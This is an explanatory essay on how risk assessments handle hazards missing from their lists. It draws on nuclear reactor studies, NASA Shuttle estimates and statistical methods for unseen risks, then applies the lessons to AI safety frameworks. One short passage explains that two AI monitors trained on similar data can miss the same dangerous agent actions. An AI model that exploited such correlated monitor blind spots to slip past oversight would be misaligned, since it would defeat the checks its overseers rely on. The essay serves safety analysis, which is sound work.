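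The most serious danger in a nuclear power plant is that the fuel in the reactor's core overheats and melts. Shutting the reactor down stops the chain reaction, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, so the fuel still needs cooling. Analysts use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to estimate the *core damage frequency*, the number of times a year they expect serious damage to the core.

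They begin with a list of *initiating events*, such as a broken pipe or a loss of electricity from the grid. For each one they draw an *event tree*, which branches forward in time according to whether each safety system works. To find the chance that a system fails, they build a fault tree that works backwards from the failure to its causes. They then multiply the probabilities along every path that ends in core damage, and add up the results:

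core damage frequency = *f*₁*p*₁ + *f*₂*p*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*p*ₙ

Here *f* is how often an initiating event happens each year, and *p* is the chance that it leads to core damage.

Suppose that an imaginary plant loses grid power once in 20 years. It has two diesel generators, and each fails to start one time in 25, so both fail by coincidence 0.16% of the time. The analysts add 0.04% for causes that would stop both, such as contaminated fuel, which makes 0.2%. If the generators fail, staff have a 90% chance of restoring power before the core overheats. The frequency of core damage from this cause is therefore 0.05 × 0.002 × 0.1, or 10 times in a million years. The analysts do the same for two other initiating events but overlook a fire in the room where the plant's control cables meet:

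| Initiating event | Frequency per year | Chance of core damage if it happens | Core damage per million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of grid power | 1 in 20 | 1 in 5,000 | 10 |
| Loss of the normal water supply | 1 in 2 | 1 in 100,000 | 5 |
| Small pipe break | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 | 5 |
| **Total the analysts report** | | | **20** |
| Cable-room fire (overlooked) | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 10 | 50 |
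| **Actual total** | | | **70** |

The true figure is three and a half times the reported one. The fire is the rarest of the four events, yet it contributes the most because it can burn through the cables of several safety systems at once. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. The analysts' margin of error might not have covered the true figure, because it reflects only their doubts about the events they listed. If they had said that their total might be wrong by a factor of three, the top of their range would have been 60, still below the true figure.

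### The Reactor Safety Study and its reviewers

*WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) traces the method to a 1953 memorandum by the statistics director at Hanford, where General Electric ran plutonium reactors. The director proposed breaking a disaster into a chain of small failures and combining their probabilities. The company's staff had trouble imagining every path to failure, and in 1964 they conceded they had not produced a working model. A contractor for the Atomic Energy Commission, the US regulator at the time, then put the yearly chance of a catastrophic accident between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10¹⁶. At the lower figure, a reactor would typically run for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. The Commission didn't believe the numbers and blamed the error largely on common-cause accidents.

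In 1972, the Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a much larger attempt. About 60 people worked on it over three years, at a cost of some $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over as regulator in January 1975, published the result that year as the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called WASH-1400. Rasmussen's team analysed two reactors and put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, with a possible error of a factor of five in either direction. In their summary, they compared nuclear power with everyday dangers, putting an American's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion, against 1 in 2 million for lightning.

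Critics thought the summary made the results look more certain and comprehensive than they were. After a congressional hearing in 1977, the NRC appointed seven experts, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) wrote in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that it is "conceptually impossible to be complete in a mathematical sense" when constructing event trees and fault trees. A real reactor has perhaps billions of possible paths from a first fault to a final outcome, and analysts can follow only a few of them, so any total remains open to doubt and revision. According to the reviewers, analysts need to show with reasonable assurance that they have omitted only small contributions.

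The reviewers called an omission significant if it would at least double the overall risk. Nobody had demonstrated such an omission in the three years since the study, but the reviewers disagreed about what to conclude. Some thought that unidentified sequences might multiply the total by a small factor at most, and certainly not by ten. Others had a "nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". In a footnote, the physicist Frank von Hippel doubted that anyone could be so confident about the sum of many known and unknown sequences in such a complex system.

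Reviewers could not tell whether the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of the probability of a core melt was too high or too low. Rasmussen's team had probably underestimated common-cause failures, but had also given operators too little credit for improvising in an emergency. The reviewers were certain only that the stated margin of error was too narrow. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

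### How the NRC treats omissions now

The NRC's current advice is NUREG-1855, *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017). It separates three kinds of uncertainty that come from a lack of knowledge. *Parameter uncertainty* concerns the numbers used in the model, such as how often a diesel generator fails to start. *Model uncertainty* arises when experts disagree about how to represent something, such as how a pump's seals behave without cooling. *Completeness uncertainty* comes from contributions to risk that are not in the model.

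Analysts know about some omissions from a risk assessment but not others. Among the known ones, a plant may have no earthquake analysis, or its analysts may have left out fires started by earthquakes because they expected these to add very little to the risk. Experts also accept that some factors matter, such as ageing equipment and the way a company organises its staff, but have not agreed how to include them.

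If a known omission could affect a decision, a plant's operator can add what is missing to the model or change the proposal so that the omission no longer matters. The operator can also try to show that the missing contribution is negligible, which is called *screening*. Sometimes a verbal argument is enough, such as that an avalanche can't hit a plant in the middle of a desert. Otherwise the operator needs numbers. One acceptable rule is to drop any initiating event with an average frequency below 1 in 100 million per year. Another is to drop events with a frequency of up to 1 in a million per year, but only if that frequency is also below a tenth of the plant's core damage frequency from internal events, and if core damage would require at least two backup systems to fail independently.

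Drouin and colleagues say each discarded accident sequence should contribute less than 1% of the core damage frequency for its type of hazard, and all of them together less than 5%. Without the combined limit, an analyst could divide a serious danger into many small sequences and discard them all.

Operators can also use a *bounding analysis*, which assumes the worst credible outcome. For example, they might assume that any fire in a room destroys everything in it and that nobody puts it out. If the risk is still negligible, they don't need a detailed study. But the guidance defines a credible outcome as one that has a sound technical basis and is "capable of being believed by relevant experts." A bounding analysis therefore protects only against misjudging the size of a known hazard, and only within the range of outcomes that experts find credible.

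Neither screening nor bounding works for an omission nobody has recognised. For these omissions, the guidance points to "other methods, such as safety margins", and refers readers to its chapter on how NRC staff review an application. The staff check the model's scope and quality and the operator's screening, but no step there addresses unrecognised omissions. The staff do ask for more justification as the estimated risk approaches the acceptable limit. This helps indirectly, because if a plant's estimated risk is a tenth of the limit, analysts could have missed nine times as much risk as they counted without the total exceeding the limit. Drouin and colleagues also recommend monitoring, feedback and corrective action, which can reveal an overlooked problem once it starts to affect the plant.

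Asking experts for more sources of uncertainty does not remove the difficulty. The NRC and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, tried this at a workshop on fires, earthquakes, shutdown conditions and the course of an accident after the core is damaged. *Joint Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Electric Power Research Institute Workshop* (2012) reports that participants raised 133 issues. The organisers described 78 of these in detail and classed only six of the 78 as completeness problems. Somebody had already recognised all six gaps, including the chance that fire damage to a circuit switches equipment on.

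### Three accidents

On March 22, 1975, a worker looking for air leaks with a candle started a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. It burned for seven hours and affected more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety. Systems meant to back each other up failed together. At the worst point, the reactor's only source of fresh water was a small pump intended for another purpose. Staff repaired the valves they needed in time, and the core did not melt.

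Fire was a known hazard that analysts had underrated. The Reactor Safety Study concluded that fires contributed negligibly to the total risk, a conclusion Lewis and colleagues found unconvincing. The final version, published seven months after the Browns Ferry fire, included an added appendix that estimated the chance of a core melt from such a fire at about 1 in 300.

The reviewers objected to the reasoning behind this figure too. Four valves had failed after five and a half hours because they ran out of compressed air, but the appendix treated the timing as random. The reviewers pointed out that, by the same logic, a car that went 250 miles on one tank of petrol would have a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next. Analysts who add a missing hazard to their list may still estimate its probability badly.

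The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began on March 28, 1979, when a pump in the plant's secondary cooling system failed. The backup pumps did not work because of an earlier maintenance error. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and stuck open, but the control panel indicated that it had closed. Cooling water escaped through the valve, and the operators, misled by their instruments, turned off pumps that the reactor needed. Part of the core melted, but the containment building kept in most of the radioactive material.

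Here the analysts had identified the right category of accident but not the sequence that occurred. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks were a more important danger than the large pipe breaks that had preoccupied regulators. Bartel notes that they had not identified a sequence in which operators misread a meter and turned off the necessary pumps. They had also studied reactors of a different design. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and rules did not adequately reflect the study's findings about small leaks and human error. A more detailed event tree might have made little difference, since the NRC was slow to act on the warnings it already had.

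At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, emergency power kept the reactors cool after the magnitude 9.0 earthquake of March 11, 2011. Then a tsunami flooded the plant and knocked out the power, and three cores melted. WASH-1400 had already identified a complete loss of power as an important route to a core melt, and the NRC had issued a rule on it in 1988. But the plant's owner, TEPCO, had handled the tsunami risk badly. Its risk assessments dealt mainly with faults inside the plant, and its defences were designed for a wave of about six metres. In 2008 its own engineers calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible. Managers asked for further study and did not raise the defences before a wave of about that height hit the plant.

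The tsunami was therefore outside the scope of the calculation, although people at the company knew of the danger. Current NRC guidance removes one cause of this mistake. Operators may not screen out a hazard merely because the plant was designed to withstand it, because a full calculation might show that the remaining risk is too high to ignore.

None of the three accidents involved an unknown unknown. Robert Budnitz, a member of Lewis's group, went further in a 2015 lecture that Bartel quotes, saying that WASH-1400 had missed no important accident sequences. This is plausible if "small leak" counts as a sequence, but harder to defend if a sequence must be specific enough to warn operators which pumps to leave running. WASH-1400's main analysis was also limited to faults that began inside a plant running at full power. Later analysts had to add to it most of the risk from earthquakes, fires,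 floods and shut-down reactors.

### Predicted and observed core damage

A core can melt from a cause that nobody listed, so a count of melted cores includes the effects of omitted hazards. If the count is much higher than analysts predicted, something is wrong with their estimates. But the count is informative only after many years of operation. If cores melt at a rate of λ per reactor-year, the chance of seeing no melts in *N* reactor-years is:

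*e*^(−λ*N*)

By 1978, the largest US commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt. If the predicted rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years was right, the chance of this was 98.5%. At ten times that rate it was still 86%, so the record was only weak evidence for the lower rate over the higher one. Lewis and colleagues noted that the prediction was less than a hundred times below the limit set by experience. They thought that if the study had missed major accidents, early signs of them might have begun to appear, but they had recognised none, with the possible exception of Browns Ferry. The Three Mile Island accident happened within months. If the prediction had been right, the chance of a core melt in the first 500 US reactor-years would have been only 1 in 40.

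By March 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. Five large cores had melted: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima. That is one for every 2,900 reactor-years, about seven times the rate in WASH-1400. How surprising this is depends on what one counts:

| What is counted | Reactor-years | Observed | Expected at 1 in 20,000 | Chance of at least this many |
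|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melted cores, worldwide | 14,500 | 5 | 0.7 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Accidents, worldwide | 14,500 | 3 | 0.7 | About 1 in 27 |
| Accidents, United States | 3,600 | 1 | 0.2 | About 1 in 6 |

The first row overstates the evidence against the prediction, because the calculation treats the five melts as independent when one tsunami caused three of them. There is also a good argument against pooling all the world's reactors, since Rasmussen's team studied American water-cooled designs and Chernobyl's reactor was very different. Safety has also improved since the 1970s, so an average over the whole period may be a poor guide to the risk at a plant running today.

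But every accident has some unusual feature, and an analyst who excludes each one for that reason will never find a prediction wrong. A broader count could also add several smaller accidents at early reactors that the table omits, such as the partial melting of fuel at Fermi 1 in Michigan in 1966.

The worldwide record is reasonable evidence that the average risk was higher than 1 in 20,000. It fits better with 1 in 4,000, the upper end of the range Rasmussen's team gave, which would imply between three and four melts. But even a clear excess would not prove that hazards were missing from the analysis, since analysts could have listed every hazard but underestimated how often pumps fail or operators make mistakes.

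### Ranking weaknesses with an incomplete list

Practitioners reply that the total was never the most useful result. Despite their criticism, Lewis and colleagues called PRA the best available guide to what matters for reactor safety. They wanted the NRC to use it much more to set priorities for research and inspection, but to be wary of the absolute figures. PRA had already proved useful in this way when Rasmussen's team found that a check valve problem was the largest contributor to core melts in one type of reactor, and operators fixed it in the plants concerned.

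The imaginary plant shows why this can work. If its owner halves the chance that both generators fail, this prevents five cases of core damage per million years, whether or not anyone has thought of the cable-room fire. The plant is safer, although the owner will believe that the change removed a quarter of the risk when it removed only about 7%.

However, the ranking leaves out any hazard the analysts omitted, so the owner might spend money on the generators when it would have done far more good in the cable room. A missing hazard can also make an improvement look more valuable than it is. A third generator would add little protection against the fire if its cables ran through the same room. Rankings can mislead even among listed hazards. Drouin and colleagues warn that analysts can distort the apparent importance of different pieces of equipment if they make more pessimistic assumptions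 about one hazard than about others.

The practitioners' reply is convincing when an operator wants to know what to fix next, but it does not help a regulator decide whether a plant is safe enough to run, because that decision depends on the total risk. Lewis and colleagues found that people had already misused WASH-1400 to make this kind of judgment. A regulator could multiply the estimated total by a correction factor to allow for omissions, but would need some basis for choosing the factor.

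### What carries over to AI

AI developers could adopt some of this practice now. They could publish the hazards they know they have left out, with a reason for each, and set a limit on the combined total of the risks they dismiss as small. They could also rank the paths to a harm they have identified without claiming to know the total risk, although their probability estimates would be much less reliable than those for pumps and valves.

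The lesson about common causes also applies to AI models that monitor an agent. Suppose two models each miss 1 in 100 of the agent's dangerous actions. If they learned from similar data, they may miss the same actions, and the share that gets past both could be close to 1 in 100, rather than the 1 in 10,000 that multiplying the two rates would suggest.

Other parts of the method depend on features of nuclear plants that AI systems lack. The NRC study found that large amounts of radioactivity could escape only if the fuel in the core melted. Analysts could therefore work backwards from a single physical event, and engineers could protect the core without knowing what would threaten it. An AI system can cause harm through a cyberattack, a conversation or a gradual loss of human control, and these share no physical event that analysts could start from.

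Reactor analysts had decades of failure records for similar equipment, including equipment from other industries. AI developers replace their models within months, and a new model may behave differently from the one they tested. Unlike a failing pipe, an attacker who uses an AI model may deliberately look for weaknesses that analysts overlooked. Reactor analysts waited decades for enough accidents to test their estimates, but they knew what to count. AI developers would first have to decide which harms are equivalent to a melted core, and a harm that nobody had thought of could be missing from both the prediction and the count.

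## Estimating the risk that is not on the list

A regulator who wants to raise a risk estimate to allow for missing hazards can use four kinds of evidence: how far earlier estimates fell short, how much separate teams' hazard lists overlap, how many recorded incidents are the only ones of their kind, and how long a system has run without failing. None of these identifies a missing hazard, but each can suggest how many hazards are missing or how much risk they add.

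### NASA's record of underestimates

NASA calls the missing part "unknown and underappreciated risk". Its staff learn a simple formula from a webinar, NASA's *Understanding Risk* (2024):

total risk = sum of the risks from individual scenarios + unknown and underappreciated risk

For the Space Shuttle, the last term was large. The Shuttle first flew in 1981, and NASA lost two orbiters with their crews, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used the programme's latest PRA and 30 years of flight experience to work out how dangerous earlier flights had been. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett) compared the results with older estimates. The physicist Feynman recorded what NASA's managers and engineers believed in *Personal observations on the reliability of the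 Shuttle*, an appendix to the official Challenger report.

| Who made the estimate | When | Chance of losing a Shuttle on one flight |
|---|---|---|
| NASA managers | Before Challenger | 1 in 100,000 |
| A contractor, from engineering judgement | 1982 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| A second contractor, using more failure data | 1983 | About 1 in 35 |
| Working engineers | Around 1986 | About 1 in 100 |
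| NASA, first in-house PRA | 1995 | 1 in 131 |
| NASA, unpublished analysis | 1998 | 1 in 234 |
| Hamlin, looking back at the first flight | 2011 | 1 in 12 |

The 1995 and 1998 figures describe a Shuttle that NASA had already improved, so they are not directly comparable with the last one. Hamlin's figure also comes from a model, which can include only hazards known by 2011. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, relays a newspaper report of a 1 in 9 risk for each of the first nine flights and a 1 in 10 risk for each of the next sixteen. If all 25 had carried a risk of 1 in 10, NASA would have had about a 27% chance of losing at most one Shuttle, which is what happened. The record is therefore compatible with the estimate but does not confirm it.

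Nobody could have calculated the Shuttle's risk as 1 in 12, but a simple count of past rocket failures came much closer to that figure than the managers did. The programme manager's 2011 claim that "there was no way to know at the time" is therefore too generous. Feynman describes how NASA's range safety officer found that 121 of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design and that great care might bring it below 1 in 100. Each Shuttle used two such rockets, so the boosters alone implied a risk of about 1 in 25 per flight, or a little under 1 in 50 with great care. NASA officials rejected the comparison because the earlier rockets had carried no crew.

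Benjamin and colleagues separated known risk from the rest by changing two entries in Hamlin's model of the first Shuttle flight: debris strikes during launch and booster failure. They replaced the hindsight figures with much lower ones, as if the Columbia and Challenger accidents had not happened. The total risk fell from 1 in 12 to 1 in 42, so the actual risk was about three and a half times what a careful PRA would have found. They estimated that the ratio was about five by Challenger's last flight.

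Before the two accidents, engineers knew that the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters could fail in the cold and that foam from the fuel tank could damage the Shuttle, so neither hazard was an unknown unknown. They underrated both dangers, partly because earlier flights had gone well. NASA's ratio therefore corrects for everything that makes a PRA too low, and nobody can tell from it how much risk comes from hazards missing from the list.

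Benjamin and colleagues found similar ratios elsewhere. Among 19 rocket families introduced between 1957 and 1998, 28% of the earliest launches failed, compared with 7% of all launches, a ratio of four. They also get a ratio of four for nuclear reactors, by comparing three accidents with the Reactor Safety Study's prediction. The ratio varied widely between rockets. It was about ten for the Soviet Soyuz and Molniya, which were developed in a great hurry, three for the American Atlas, and close to one for Delta, whose designers had already replaced the unreliable parts of its predecessor.

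A high early failure rate has causes other than unforeseen hazards, such as inexperienced manufacturing. Cross and Vesely explain in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that a PRA typically describes a mature vehicle, after testing and flight have removed many early faults. An analyst who listed every hazard could still be far too optimistic about the first launch.

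From these cases, Benjamin and colleagues derived margins for systems that have not yet flown. The margin is the extra risk to allow for, as a multiple of the known risk:

| Type of system | Margin | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| At least 125 flights, with risk no longer falling | 0 | Four mature launch systems |
| New, but with familiar technology, little time pressure and safety ahead of cost | About 1 | Delta |
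| New technology and time pressure, but with safety ahead of cost and open management | About 2 | The Shuttle, had it flown with its post-Columbia improvements |
| New technology and time pressure, cost or schedule at least equal to safety, hierarchical management | About 4 | The Shuttle as it was |
| Technology well beyond past experience, extreme time pressure, safety clearly second | Up to 9 | Soyuz and Molniya |

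If *T* is the highest total risk a regulator will accept and *M* is the margin, the known risk must be no higher than:

*T* / (1 + *M*)

With a limit of 1 in 100 and a margin of 4, the designers would have to show that the known risk is 1 in 500 or less. The *NASA Risk Management Handbook* (Dezfuli, Guarro and colleagues, 2024) includes the same calculation in reverse. If analysts find a 1% chance of losing the crew, and history suggests multiplying by five, the total risk is 5%.

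The margins are a reasonable default for a new rocket, and certainly better than the margin of zero that a regulator assumes by taking a PRA at face value. But most rows rest on one or two programmes, so other researchers could have drawn the boundaries differently. Benjamin and colleagues also warn that the margins do not apply to an analysis that knowingly leaves out important sources of risk. AI development today seems to belong near the bottom of the table, but a developer would have to calculate its known risk before it could multiply that risk by five or ten.

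How fast the margin should shrink is also unclear, since operating a system makes it safer only if people find and fix its faults. Benjamin and colleagues fitted a smooth curve in which the total risk halves about every 40 flights, but Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk fell in steps, mostly after the accidents, and barely fell over the first 25 flights.

Feynman also estimated future surprises in a single component, the Shuttle's main engine. In about 250,000 seconds of running, mostly on test stands, the engines had 16 serious failures, 13 in the first half of that time and three in the second. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one new surprise. An engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, which gave a chance of about 1 in 500 per engine per mission, before counting the problems engineers already knew about. Managers had claimed 1 in 100,000. No Shuttle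 was ever lost to a main engine failure, which is unsurprising under either estimate, but Feynman had based his on a record that others could check.

### Adding unknown causes to the risk model

NASA analysts have also tried to build the track record into the PRA itself. Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, add a branch for "unknown failure causes" to a fault tree. Nobody can calculate that branch from its parts, so they work it out by subtraction. Let *P*K be the chance of failure from known causes, *P*U the chance from unknown causes, and *P*T the chance from any cause. If known and unknown causes are independent:

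*P*T = *P*K + *P*U − *P*K × *P*U

*P*U = (*P*T − *P*K) / (1 − *P*K)

Suppose a PRA of a new rocket gives a 10% chance of failure, while experts who know similar rockets expect 30%. The chance of failure from unknown causes is then 0.2 / 0.9, or about 22%. It is slightly more than 20% because both kinds of failure could occur on the same flight.

Everett and Dezfuli then replace these single figures with ranges and use Bayes' theorem to revise the experts' belief in light of the PRA. This requires a completeness factor, the share of the true risk that a PRA usually captures. If analysts believe the share is about 30%, a PRA result of 10% points to a total risk of about 33%. A higher PRA result can therefore also raise the estimate of unknown risk, which makes sense if the same carelessness produced both the known and unknown risks.

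The method has practical advantages over a flat margin because analysts can give the unknown branch more weight in a subsystem that nobody has tested much, and less after successful flights, which would hardly change an ordinary PRA. However, analysts need a source for *P*T. For rockets they can use history, since failure rates have rarely fallen below about 1 in 200 launches, and a new design is unlikely to do much better. Everett and Dezfuli accept that someone with no belief about the total would have no grounds even to suspect unknown causes. For a kind of catastrophe that has never happened, the total would be a guess, and so would the result of the subtraction.

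### Overlap between two teams' lists

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many of a second catch carry marks. The same method, *capture-recapture*, works on hazard lists. If one team finds *n*₁ hazards, another finds *n*₂, and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Suppose the teams find 30 and 24 hazards, with 18 in common. The second team found 18 of the first team's 30, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all hazards, the total is 24 / 0.6 = 40. Together the teams listed 30 + 24 − 18 = 36, so about four are on neither list.

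The calculation assumes that a hazard on the first team's list is no more likely than any other to be on the second's. This assumption fails when the teams think alike. Suppose the system has 100 hazards, 40 familiar to people with the teams' training and 60 that neither team would think of. If the first team finds 75% of the familiar ones and the second finds 60%, independently, they will typically list 30 and 24, with 18 in common. The estimate is again four missing hazards, but the true number is 64, because the overlap shows only how thoroughly the teams searched among the hazards both could think of.

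The estimate is also too low in less extreme cases, because obvious hazards tend to appear on both lists and obscure ones on neither, which inflates the overlap. If the teams divide the work, so that one studies the machinery and the other the staff, the estimate is too high, because their lists will barely overlap even if they have found nearly everything.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a match. Two London teams studying a warfarin clinic found 61 and 72 risks, and fewer than half the risks on each list appeared on the other. If 30 risks matched, the estimated total is about 146, including 43 on neither list. If a stricter judge accepted only 20 matches, the estimated total rises to about 220, including 107 on neither list.

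If the teams have similar training, the estimate is best read as a minimum. A large estimate is a good reason to keep looking, but a small one is weak evidence that the search is finished. A developer could get better evidence by recruiting a second team with a different background, such as nurses or fraud investigators. Asking two language models would probably help less, since they learned from much of the same text.

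### Incidents that are the only ones of their kind

An organisation with a record of incidents can use a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German codes in the Second World War. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a kind nobody has yet recorded:

chance of a new kind = number of kinds seen exactly once / total number of observations

Suppose a company has recorded 200 incidents with its AI agents, and 14 of them are the only ones of their kind. The chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is about 14 / 200, or 7%. To see why, imagine removing one incident from the record at random and treating it as the next to arrive. It would look new only if it was one of the 14.

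The method is attractive because it needs no theory about the unseen kinds. But it assumes that the next incident comes from the same mix as the last 200, and its result depends on how finely people sort the incidents. If staff describe every incident in enough detail, all 200 are unique and the estimate is 100%, while if they use two broad headings, it will probably be zero. The 7% is also not the chance of an unlisted hazard, because a kind that is new to the record may already be on the hazard list.

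Most importantly for safety, the estimate does not measure severity. Suppose that one incident in 10,000 is of a kind that kills 5,000 people, and none has happened yet. A record of 200 incidents has a 98% chance of missing it, so the company would probably get the same 7% whether or not this danger existed. Yet the danger would add an average of half a death to every incident, which could easily exceed the harm from everything in the record. The method works best for frequent, mostly minor surprises that an organisation can learn from without serious harm.

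### What a clean record can rule out

When a system has never failed, its record can still put an upper limit on the risk. If the chance of failure is *p* on each of *n* independent trials, the chance of no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives, when *n* is large:

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

The 95% upper bound is the risk of failure per trial above which a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is about 1%. It covers unlisted hazards as well as listed ones, because counting failures doesn't require knowing what might cause them.

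Before the Challenger accident, the Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. The approximate bound is 3 / 24, or 12.5%, and the exact one is 11.7%, so those flights could not rule out even the 1 in 9 (11.1%) risk in the newspaper report. To support the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, NASA would have needed 300,000 flights without a loss, or more than 800 years of daily flights.

The bound can also be too low, because trials are rarely as alike as the formula assumes. Challenger took off in unusually cold weather, so earlier launches on warmer days were a poor guide. Counting each flight only as a success or a failure also leaves out warning signs. Hot gas had eroded the O-rings on several earlier flights, and officials treated the safe landings as evidence that erosion was acceptable. Feynman compared this to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

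For AI, the bound can be unhelpful even when the number of trials is very large. After a million conversations without a serious incident, the bound is three in a million per conversation. A service that handles ten million conversations a day could still have about 30 serious incidents daily.

### Putting a number on "none of the above"

Where there is no useful record, people can still judge how likely an unlisted danger is. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, over the next hundred years. He gives about 1 in 30 for "unforeseen" risks from human activity, the same as for engineered pandemics and a third of his figure for AI that does not share human values. His total for all causes is about 1 in 6, so the unforeseen part is roughly a fifth of it.

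Ord can use a version of the clean record for natural dangers. Humanity has survived for at least 2,000 centuries, which by the 3/*n* rule puts an upper bound of about 0.15% per century on the risk of natural extinction, including from hazards nobody has identified. Only survivors could make this argument, and philosophers dispute how much that weakens it. He can't do the same for dangers from new technology, which have existed for less than a century. Instead he asks what scientists in 1930 would have put on a list of existential risks for the following hundred years. They would have missed most of the human-made risks in his book.

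That comparison is a good reason to reject zero, but it gives little reason to prefer 1 in 30 to 1 in 10 or 1 in 300. Ord says that each of his estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Estimates based on judgement may also tend to be low, since even car mechanics gave "all other problems" too small a share when researchers removed branches from the fault tree. Ord puts the unforeseen risk at about a quarter of the foreseen risk, while NASA's typical margin is four times the known risk. NASA's margin also corrects for known hazards that analysts underrated, so the two ratios measure different things, but the gap between them still shows how much room there is for disagreement.

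AI developers' safety frameworks generally contain no estimate of the risk from unidentified hazards. Collman, Rogero and Brewer (2025), in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, reviewed five frameworks, in versions published between December 2023 and March 2025, and found no process for producing probabilities. They want each developer to publish an estimate of the total risk it is creating, including risk from unknown sources, explain how it reached that estimate, and state the highest remaining risk it would accept. A statement such as "a 5% chance of catastrophic outcomes through pathways we have not anticipated" would qualify. They argue that even a guess to the nearest power of ten would help, because a 20% chance of disaster calls for very different decisions from a 0.2% chance.

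Part of their case holds even if no one can produce such numbers. Anthropic's policy at the time promised a compelling case that no omitted threat model posed a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues point out that this promise covers each omitted threat model separately. The NRC sets a combined limit for discarded accident sequences, but the promise included no such limit, so 50 omitted threat models with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each could together add nearly 5%.

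The obvious objection is that a figure for unknown AI risks would have no basis. A developer has no fleet of earlier systems that caused comparable disasters, no full PRA to multiply, and no way to find out afterwards whether 5% was right. Publishing a number might make a guess look like a measurement, and a company that wants to keep going has an incentive to guess low. The Shuttle estimates support this worry. In the early 1980s they differed by a factor of almost 3,000, and the lowest came from the managers responsible for flying it.

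Collman and colleagues anticipate a milder version of this objection, that critics would call the developers' numbers wrong, and reply that inviting such criticism is largely the point. The Shuttle case supports this reply. NASA's managers had put the risk of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per launch, so Feynman could show that their figure absurdly implied a launch every day for 300 years with only one loss. He could not have done this if they had said only that the risk was acceptably low.

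The demand is therefore reasonable as a way to expose a developer's assumptions, but much weaker as a basis for granting permission. A regulator who allowed any project with a stated total risk below 1% would mostly reward developers for choosing a smaller number for the part of the risk that nobody can check.

### When the next surprise is a different kind

All these methods assume that future surprises will resemble past ones. NASA's margins carry over only if a new system goes wrong in roughly the way old rockets did. Capture-recapture assumes that the missing hazards are about as easy to find as the listed ones. The two methods based on records assume that future incidents and trials will be like past ones. Even Ord's appeal to 1930 assumes that the coming century will produce new dangers somewhat as the last one did.

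This assumption failed for the Shuttle even though its design was already old. In the late 1990s, to comply with a federal directive, NASA stopped using Freon, a CFC, to apply foam to the fuel tank. More debris then hit the Shuttle, and in Hamlin's model the total risk rose by about 80%. An estimate based on the previous decade's flights would have been out of date immediately, because of a change made for reasons unrelated to flight safety.

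AI developers make large changes to their systems every few months, and attackers look for methods that did not appear in earlier incidents. A million harmless conversations with a chatbot are therefore weak evidence that its successor will be safe, particularly if the successor can also run code, spend money or operate laboratory equipment.

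## Safeguards that work without naming the hazard

A circuit breaker cuts off the electricity when too much current flows through a wire. It works whether the cause is a faulty kettle, a nail through a cable or something no electrician has ever seen. Engineers can protect people this way even when they cannot identify a hazard or estimate how much risk it adds.

A safeguard that works without naming the hazard responds to a symptom, a lost function or a harmful consequence. It helps against an unlisted hazard only if the hazard has an effect that somebody has named and there is time to respond to that effect. Where people rely on several safeguards, one cause must not be able to defeat them all.

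### Reactor procedures after Three Mile Island

Before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, operators could choose a procedure only after working out which accident they were facing, and an accident that nobody had listed had no procedure of its own. *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants* (Lochbaum, 2016) reports that even the correct procedure gave them little help when the equipment it relied on was broken.

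After the accident, the industry wrote new procedures around *critical safety functions*, the things that must keep happening if radioactive material is to stay inside the plant. *Safety Analysis Background for Farley Units 1 & 2* (1985), written for a plant in Alabama, lists six in order of priority:

1. Keep the nuclear chain reaction stopped.
2. Keep the fuel cool.
3. Keep a heat sink, meaning somewhere for the reactor's heat to go.
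4. Keep the reactor vessel and its pipes intact.
5. Keep the containment building intact.
6. Keep the right amount of water in the reactor's cooling system.

Engineers derived these functions from three physical barriers: the fuel and its metal casing, the vessel and pipes that hold the cooling water, and the containment building. An accident can begin in countless ways, but radioactive material from the core must get past all three barriers to reach the public. A short list of functions can therefore protect people even from accidents whose causes nobody identified in advance.

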